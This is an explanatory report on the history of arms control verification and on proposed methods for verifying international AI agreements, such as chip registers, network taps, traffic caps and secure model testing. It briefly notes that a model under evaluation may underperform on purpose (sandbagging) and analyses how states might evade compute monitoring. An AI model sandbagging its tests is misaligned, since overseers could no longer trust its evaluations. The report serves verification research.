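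The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Outsiders knew of the outbreak but could not identify its cause. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Much better evidence came from a Soviet scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The United States later helped pay for the clean-up. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) puts American spending on threat reduction in the former Soviet Union, which covered nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, at more than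 $1 billion a year.

Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not detect violations and would expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies.

Unlike the biological convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, has a verification system. Each party declares its weapons, its weapons plants and the civilian factories that handle certain listed chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the convention had 193 parties by December 2025, and the OPCW finished the disarmament of all declared stockpiles in 2023.

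Any party can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere on another party's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. This is a much stronger right than the test-ban treaty's, which requires a vote in favour of each visit. But according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested one since 1997. The organisation explains that states have preferred improvised missions, which it has sent to places including Syria, Iraq and Britain. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, think states hold back when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing.

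The improvised missions in Syria did only part of the job. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a programme that outsiders believed it had eliminated by 2016. OPCW investigators later established that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The government fell in December 2024, and its successor promised to cooperate. OPCW (2026) reports that its teams have visited 20 locations since March 2025, at least two of which may be sites Syria should have declared.

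### Iraq's undeclared plants

Nuclear inspectors had met the same difficulty in Iraq. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors audit declared plants by measuring the uranium and plutonium, sealing containers, installing cameras and comparing the results with the operator's records. If fuel goes missing from a declared reactor, they should notice.

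An audit of a country's records will not find a plant that the records omit. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that the location of nuclear facilities "can often be ascertained by unilateral means", and that inspectors were needed mainly to learn what went on inside.

Iraq showed how badly inspections could fail. During the 1980s its declared reactors and fuel passed regular inspections while it secretly built plants to enrich uranium, partly at the research centre the inspectors were visiting, where they went only to the buildings Iraq had declared. One of its enrichment methods used giant magnets. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. American intelligence also missed the scale of the programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991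 and the Security Council gave them far wider access. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that even then Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

The IAEA responded by swabbing surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose whether to accept. A state that accepts it reports on much more of its nuclear industry and admits inspectors at short notice to places beyond its declared sites. Swabbing was a technical advance, but the main gap had been access, since anyone who entered the right building in 1990 would have seen the magnets.

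### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

States rarely give inspectors unrestricted access, even when they intend to keep their promises. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors can learn about weaknesses that a hostile state could exploit, even when they find no violation.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. In each period a secret effort costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. Success would bring the cheat a gain $G$. The most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance is $S$, which the cheat loses if the effort succeeds or if the watcher detects it first, with probability $\tau$. Leaving out their discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if

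$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $k = 1$, $S = 30$ and $G = 100$, the right-hand side is 9, so the minimum transparency a deal requires is a 22 per cent chance that the watcher detects an effort in each period. If the weapon is more valuable and $G$ is 250, the right-hand side is 24 and the minimum rises to 78 per cent.

There is also a maximum level of inspection, because the more the watcher sees, the better it could do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If that point comes at the level of inspection that gives a 50 per cent chance of detection, a deal is possible for the less valuable weapon but not for the more valuable one. For the more valuable weapon, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the watcher would be too dangerous for the state it is watching.

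Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The conclusion depends on their assumption that enough access will make any cheating visible. That is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for germs, which a small laboratory can grow from a sample in a test tube.

Their best evidence comes from Iraq after 1991. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for concealing the programmes also handled Saddam's personal security, and he lived in the palaces where weapons work might have been hidden. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots against him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger that inspections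 posed to the regime. American leaders mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The argument also fits the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. These treaties had no inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

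Coe and Vaynman's argument fits other cases less well. Khrushchev would not accept more than three sealed seismographs in 1963, although the devices would have revealed almost nothing of military use. Nixon's White House did not want a MIRV ban at all. Coe and Vaynman reply to such objections that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal, but a rival has little reason to sign away its chance to catch up. They are also too confident that fuller inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion of Iraq, since the United States had been trying to overthrow Saddam for years.

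### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the conflict between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. One factor is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to get closer. The other factor is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors who come to check one weapon will also learn about many other things. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone".

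Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies into 29 cases, counting some more than once because they changed over time. Five fell in the dead zone, where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and civilian use is widespread: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not prove that it was harmless. Talks in the 1980s failed too. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but it has few uses outside weapons and electricity, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that this made intrusive safeguards acceptable. They expect military AI to fall in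 the dead zone.

Biotechnology is the only dead-zone technology with an agreement, and Vaynman and Volpe count the biological convention as support for their theory because nobody can verify compliance with it. This makes the theory hard to refute. Their treatment of chemical weapons is a bigger problem. They describe both chemical and biological weapons as specialised arms whose civilian counterparts are used throughout the economy, yet they class chemical technology as niche and modern biotechnology as integrated. If they had put chemical technology in the dead zone, a convention with 193 parties and routine inspections would be evidence against their theory. They acknowledge that the chemical case is an unusual mixture, and that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets.

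The two theories also differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze missile numbers in 1964 but succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say satellites mattered little, and credit the move of ICBMs into silos while space rockets stayed on open launch pads, which let analysts tell them apart. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by 1972. All three changed between the two dates, so these two cases cannot show which mattered most. Vaynman has since argued in a book that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can open the way to agreements, which fits the case of Gorbachev and the INF Treaty.

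### Counting treaties at Uppsala

A larger set of cases might help to separate such explanations. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, built by researchers at Uppsala University. They classify the contents of each agreement in detail, including any arrangements for checking compliance. In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days analysing the data, which then covered 128 agreements.

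Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari count 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, finds that the parties to two-state treaties inspect each other in 58 of 61 cases, while international bodies do almost half of the checking in treaties with more members. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, reports that states concluded 17 new agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and that nearly 40 per cent of all the agreements had no oversight. Satellites and seismographs kept improving after 2000, so a lack of sensors cannot explain the drop.

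In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant link between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. They suspect that domestic politics explains the failures instead. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only signatories, and a government that cannot tolerate inspections may never sign.

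These studies were done quickly, and their numbers should be read with caution. Chennery and colleagues attribute the same 99 mechanisms to 31 agreements, not 33. Wan, Tefera and colleagues describe verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but in most of the 99 mechanisms, rivals check each other. The zero for the 2000s may also depend on how the treaties were coded. A 2006 treaty made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone and required its members to accept IAEA inspections. Many states also brought the Additional Protocol into force in that decade, which a count of new treaties could easily miss.

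In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. START scored highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty at 17.35, although the convention has no inspectors and the Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers anywhere on the continent at any time. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how hard it would be to cheat.

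### The lags side by side

The table gives the four dates for each kind of limit. For chemical and biological weapons, existence is dated from their use in the First World War, when armies released gas and saboteurs infected livestock.

| What states wanted to limit | Existence | Detectability | Confidence | Reliance | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air | 1945 | 1949 | 1958 | 1963 | Political |
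| Underground nuclear tests | 1957 | Late 1960s | Disputed for small tests | 1974 above 150 kt; 1996 for all, not in force | Technical, then political |
| ICBM launchers | 1957 | 1960 | 1961 to 1968 | 1972 | Both |
| MIRV missiles | 1968 | 1968, in flight tests | Disputed | 1979, never ratified; 1991 | Political, then technical |
| Mobile missiles (SS-20) | 1976 | 1988, with inspectors | 1987 | 1987 | Political |
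| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea | 1970s | 1989, in a known launch tube | None | None | Both |
| Bomb material from civil plants | 1945 | 1960s, at declared plants | 1968, shaken in 1991 | 1968 | Political (access) |
| Chemical weapons stocks | 1915 | Whenever inspectors had access | By 1993 | 1993 | Political |
| Biological weapons stocks | 1915 | None | None | None; the 1972 ban relies on no sensor | Technical |

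Missing sensors account for only the first three years of the delay for ICBM launchers and about the first ten for underground tests. Verified limits on chemical weapons took 78 years, and little of that delay was technical, because inspectors could have counted gas shells in 1925 if governments had let them in. Biological weapons are the one case in which the technical means of verification are still missing. Governments signed a ban anyway, and one of its main sponsors broke it on a huge scale.

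These dates cannot give a typical lag. The interval from existence to reliance on verification was 18 years for tests in the air, 15 for ICBM launchers, 11 for mobile missiles and 78 for chemical weapons, an average of about 30. That average understates the lag because it leaves out the unfinished cases, which are biological weapons, at 111 years so far, and cruise missiles at sea.

Treaties that nobody attempted leave no date. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, reduces this problem by recording agreements that states proposed after 1945 as well as those they signed, but no list can include proposals that diplomats never made because they knew nobody could check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe help by starting from technologies instead of treaties, but they leave out components such as microprocessors. The table above has a similar gap. It has no row for stored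 nuclear warheads because no treaty has ever limited their number.

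## What an agreement on AI would have to detect, and what can be detected now, 2023–2026

Since 2023, several researchers have looked for a way out of the dead zone in which Vaynman and Volpe place military AI. They focus on the chips AI needs, which inspectors can count.

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference. Companies do both in data centres, which may hold many thousands of specialised chips. Many proposed agreements start with the amount of computing used in training, because it is a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

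### Three possible rules

The evidence that inspectors need depends on the rule. The table compares three that governments might consider.

| Rule | What inspectors would have to observe | What might escape them |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on the compute used to train a model | How many chips each party has, and how long they spend on each training run | Unregistered chips; one run split among many small sites |
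| A safety test before a model is released | That the tested model is the one in use, and that no untested model is in use | A swapped model; a copy running elsewhere |
| A halt to AI systems doing AI research | What people ask the systems to do, and which experiments they run | Research that resembles ordinary programming |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the training their owner reported, confirm that those models have the required properties, account for all the work done in known data centres, and find any hidden data centres. Nuclear safeguards also separate checking declared sites from finding hidden ones, and Iraq passed its audits while it was building secret plants.

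A halt to automated research would be the hardest of the three to check, because a system doing AI research writes code, runs experiments and reads the results, much as it would on any other software project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) leaves open where the boundary of forbidden research should lie. It notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that few people can currently advance the frontier, so inspectors would have few people to follow. It also predicts that AI systems will take over more of the work, in which case fewer people would know about a violation but more of the evidence would pass through chips.

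### Chips in place of uranium

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) compared AI chips to uranium centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, material for a bomb, and the same chips can train a permitted model or a forbidden one. Shavit proposed tracking the chips and making each one keep a record of its work.

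Under this design, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments. It also stores a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Anyone with the copy can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work out the weights from the hash alone. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask the owner for the transcripts that explain them. They repeat a few short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results.

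Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a fraction $q$ of an owner's chips took part in a forbidden run over a year, the number $n$ that inspectors must check that year to have a probability $p$ of finding at least one is about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-0.95\,q)}.$$

The factor 0.95 allows for chips that have not saved a copy in the past month. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and secretly uses 4,000 of them. Then $q = 0.04$, and checking about 60 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of catching it. Ten such chips could repeat the training of GPT-3, a model from 2020, in a year. Inspectors would need to check more than 24,000 chips for the same chance of finding one of those ten.

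For runs of about $10^{25}$ operations, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be enough worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide and 1,000 checks a year by each inspector. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 50 million chips would require about 1,160 inspectors.

The training transcript is the weakest part of the design. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of checking that a transcript is genuine, and Shavit left finding a reliable method as an open problem. Inspectors would also need a way to recognise other work done on the chips, such as climate modelling. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 might lack the necessary security features.

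Baker worked out how inspectors could account for chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Monitors would watch the gates of chip factories, as Americans did at Votkinsk, and inspectors would ask to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers at data centres. Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable ones in 2023. But enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find with a swab, and chips leave no comparable trace. Inspectors would also have to establish what a piece of software did, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

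### Finding data centres and counting chips

Satellites can detect the largest sites. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw about 1 kilowatt, 10,000 chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat and need enough cooling equipment and power lines to handle that load. Analysts can look for this equipment in photographs, measure the heat with infrared sensors and compare it with electricity records if they can get them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, lists visual and infrared satellite surveillance among the proposed policies. Smaller sites give off less heat and need less equipment, so a state could make detection harder by dividing 10,000 chips among ten distant buildings.

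This is partly why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips. Each government would declare its chips for a register, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. New chips would enter the register at the factory. Inspections could start at once if governments allowed them, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that satellite monitoring would take less than a year to prepare. Neither method can find chips that a government hid before the register began.

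Chips might also help verify their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this method as new but not invasive, and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for AI agreements. Each chip must sign its replies with a secret key, and if a government extracted that key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

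### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to learn what the chips compute. Features inside the chip would give the most detail. Many chips already refuse to run unapproved built-in software, and Baker and colleagues think similar features could record a chip's activity. But a government would have to trust the chip's maker, which may be based in the rival country, and owners might have to replace older chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

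A network tap records the data that passes between chips or servers. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how rival states could use one:

1. A passive splitter in the optical cable copies the traffic to a simple device that calculates hashes. The inspecting side receives the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
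2. The inspecting side later chooses some records at random, and the owner must produce the data behind them. If the owner has altered the data, the hashes will not match.
3. Isolated computers supplied by both sides run the declared job again and compare the output with the record.
4. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

Even light sampling can be effective, because a government that cheats has to avoid detection every time. If it runs 50,000 forbidden jobs and inspectors check one job in 10,000, the chance that they miss all of the forbidden ones is less than 1 per cent.

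Honest operators will sometimes fail the check too, because repeating a calculation on different machines can give slightly different results, and stray radiation can flip a bit in memory. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day. If they checked five million honest jobs a day and one in a million failed to match, they would have five false alarms. Governments would need an agreed way to investigate mismatches, or a cheat could blame every one on a fault.

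Cankaya wants a system that engineers could install in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that they can meet these targets. Two companies, Ulyssean and Amodo, have built prototype taps, but *Fides*, an open-source test project, reports that Amodo rated only four of 17 necessary pieces of engineering work as active. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for a data centre's outside connection, meant to stop the monitoring equipment from leaking secrets. A summary of the paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The paper does not cover hidden chips.

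Inspectors could also compare declared work with a site's total capacity. Suppose they visit a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and can account for 95 per cent of a month's work. The remaining 5 per cent is 15,000 chip-days. By Shavit's figures, that is enough for four runs the size of GPT-3, but a run of $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take 1.47 million chip-days, or about eight years of unexplained work at that rate. This method therefore suits a high cap much better than a low one.

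A chip's power use gives some evidence of what it is doing, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200, taken with sensors from Amodo. The paper also cites recordings from this type of chip that include training hidden inside work declared as inference. Scher and Thiergart doubted that power readings alone would be enough against a government trying to disguise its work.

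### Capping the traffic between servers

Restricting what chips can do may be simpler than recording what they do. During training, groups of chips work on copies of the same model and must keep exchanging their adjustments to the weights, whereas during inference each group can answer questions without exchanging data with the others.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate how much data must be exchanged to train a model with 671 billion weights and to answer questions with it. In training, a server has to exchange an update of about 1.3 terabytes roughly every ten seconds. Answering questions on 72 chips requires exchanging only about 1.4 megabytes a second. A cap between these two rates would let the chips serve customers but prevent them from training a large model efficiently.

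In one comparison, using two servers with two Nvidia chips each, training moved about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as inference, which moved about 10 kilobytes a second. The proposed cap on this traffic was 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to the cap, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin then tried to evade the cap with DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for a while before the servers combine their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send at the proposed cap. They conclude that the cap withstood the attempt, but the delay it imposed became about a hundred times shorter, and better training methods could reduce the traffic further.

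The experiment was small, and the language models trained in it had 8 billion weights or fewer. The system relied on the owner to report its own traffic honestly. Loading a model onto the chips also broke the cap, so a working system would need an exception for loading that a cheater could not exploit. Cankaya argues that such coarse measures are not enough for rules about what a model may do, because permitted and forbidden uses produce similar traffic.

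### Testing a model without handing it over

A developer will not give a rival government its weights, and the rival will not reveal its test questions in case the developer trains the model to pass them. Both would stay secret if each side inspected the testing program, then loaded its own material onto an isolated or encrypted computer that releases only the agreed score. Inspectors can compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the model in use to check that they are the same.

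According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated how two parties can inspect such code together. Unlike a human inspector, a program can be designed to retain nothing beyond the result. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a determined government, and that the science of testing models is still young. Even perfectly secure chips will not help if the test misses a dangerous ability. A model may also perform badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists this among the open challenges.

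### Interviews and whistleblowers

Training a large model takes many people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. The others are chip features, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The layers are largely independent, so a government that defeats one still has to defeat the rest.

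Methods that rely on people need no new hardware and could reveal violations of any of the three rules. Their reliability is hard to estimate, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are. The nuclear record gives some reason to value them. By Baker's count, the IAEA has investigated secret nuclear plants in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly on tips from intelligence agencies. But such evidence can come late. The defector who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme came forward more than fifteen years after the Soviet Union signed the ban.

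### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power data | Large data centres | Less than a year | Small sites |
| Chip registers and visits | Chips missing from declared sites | Now, with access | Chips that nobody declared |
| Timing a chip's replies | A chip that has moved too far | Existing technology, but needs secure chips | Stolen keys |
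| Features built into chips | What each chip computed | Unsolved technical problems | Distrust of the manufacturer |
| Network taps and re-running | Work that differs from the declaration | Early prototypes | False alarms; hidden chips |
| Traffic caps | Large training runs on inference chips | Tested on two servers | Training that needs little traffic |
| Secure test rooms | What a declared model can do | Demonstrations | Poor tests; sandbagging |
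| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that someone reveals | Now | Loyal or frightened staff |

Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose hardware in each data centre and a jointly checked data centre to analyse the results. They deliberately assumed a hard case, in which developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss, and military and intelligence agencies would use AI too. They expected that even five years of effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

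For all of these methods, more access can make up for weaker technology. Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's report need years of research, but they think governments could verify many agreements even at very short notice if they were willing to admit inspectors.

### Silos, flight tests and copied weights

Large data centres, like missile silos, are easier to monitor because they take a long time to build, cannot move and are visible from orbit. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving an old one, just as they could not be used to count warheads. A training run spread over many small sites would be harder to detect, as mobile missiles are.

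Training also resembles the flight tests of MIRV missiles in that it produces the best evidence of a new capability, and that evidence fades once the work is finished. The weights of a leading model, some hundreds of gigabytes, fit on a portable drive, and Shavit notes that people could copy them undetected. So a cap on training has to be in force before a dangerous model exists, just as a ban on MIRVs had to come before either side finished testing.

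Better algorithms weaken a cap on compute, just as better missiles weakened a limit on launchers. If developers halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a secret run that once took 4,000 chips would take 500 after three years. By the formula above, inspectors would then have to check about 480 chips instead of 60 to have the same chance of finding it. Governments could lower the cap to keep up, but each reduction would bring more ordinary work under inspection.

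### Are the difficulties "historically manageable"?

Baker concluded in 2023 that preparation could turn the challenges of verifying AI agreements "from unprecedented to historically manageable". He was referring to rules on training large models with thousands of specialised chips. For this, researchers would have to develop inspection methods that were secure and affordable and that protected secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly.

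He supports this by answering each likely objection with a nuclear precedent. States told rivals where their missile bases were and let inspectors near secret centrifuges, so they might also disclose data centres and let inspectors near chips. He roughly estimates that AI inspections would cost less than ten times as much as the IAEA's. He finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though he acknowledges that few states are known to have tried to cheat under them.

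The argument is weaker than it looks because its precedents come from different agreements, whereas an AI agreement might have to overcome commercial secrecy, military secrecy, wide civilian use and determined cheating all at once. Baker expects governments to accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons while they consider AI the smaller danger. The state of the prototypes shows that his first condition is still unmet. His conclusion also does not cover a halt on automated research, which may not need a large training run.

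The pace of AI development is a more serious objection. The Alva Myrdal Centre's AMC Insights (2026) points out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997 because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Baker's flexible system partly answers this objection. He notes that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, while changes that needed approval from national parliaments took years longer.

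Even if inspectors keep up with the technology, they may have less time to act on what they find. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty about five years after Russia had begun developing the missile, and Baker thinks the warning still came before the missile gave Russia a large advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which countries stop advancing their best AI systems but keep adding chips. A secret project with more chips catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the time left to respond shrinks each month. In Gan's simulations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until about month 32.

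## Proposals to build AI verification before an agreement, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 a growing number of researchers argued that the United States should pay for verification research before any AI agreement exists, as it did with Project Vela while diplomats were still arguing over a test ban. Early proposals usually listed this research among other measures. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) included a "Designated Verification Project" among seven safety features for a hypothetical single US government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every mental task. By the end of 2026 advocates had detailed plans and a few prototypes, and the US and Chinese governments had begun to talk.

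### The politics of 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the main AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,300 people signed. They asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were worried about AI systems that do AI research, and believed that companies were close to fully automating it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in which experts would set thresholds for the riskiest automated research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work or to wider use of existing models.

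On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment.

Later that month President Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. (Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI.) On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning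 each other of serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state account in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. On the same day Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). On 16 November the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent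 in foreign data centres. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Neither government announced a way to check these commitments. A channel for reporting incidents hardly needs one, but the promise about military decisions does, because an outsider cannot tell whether an officer considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it. The promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, which also did not rely on sensors to check compliance.

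### The case for a new Project Vela

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as models. It mainly argues that verification tools should be ready if governments decide they want an agreement. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it would gain from a programme to develop these tools.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimates in a Center for Humane Technology interview, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, that even a finished design for a verifiable chip would take about two years to come into wide use. Designers have to fix a chip's design about a year before production starts, and new chips need at least another year to make up most of the world's computing power. Fist says that many people at the leading companies expect AI systems that can design their own successors within 18 months. If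 they are right, an early agreement would have to rely on inspectors and on devices that engineers can add to existing data centres.

Better tools could also allow narrower agreements. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, wrote on 1 December that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking activity in a running one are not ready. He describes himself as a non-expert who relied heavily on AI for research, but the Institute for Progress reaches the same conclusion. The INF Treaty's negotiators similarly chose a total ban, which was easier to check than a limit.

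*Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) gives a reason to build verification that applies even without a treaty. If researchers find a way to make AI systems safer at every level of performance, competing developers may use the gain to push performance further and end up little safer than before. They could hold back if each could confirm that the others were doing the same.

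The Institute for Progress has the most detailed plan. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, to lead much of the work with industry.

| Proposal | What it would do | Scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verification Consortium | Bring together government, companies and donors to choose goals and fund teams | Not given |
| Hardware testbeds | Let engineers try out, tamper with and break prototypes | Over $3 million for one rack of servers; tens of millions for an ideal cluster |
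| Prizes | Reward solutions to well-defined problems, and run a contest in cheating | Contest clusters of under 1 megawatt |
| Fully verifiable data centre | Show that the parts work together at an acceptable cost | Several pilot projects |
| DARPA and National Science Foundation programmes | Build complete prototypes and pay for the underlying science | Not given |
| Intelligence work | Find foreign data centres that nobody has declared | Not given |

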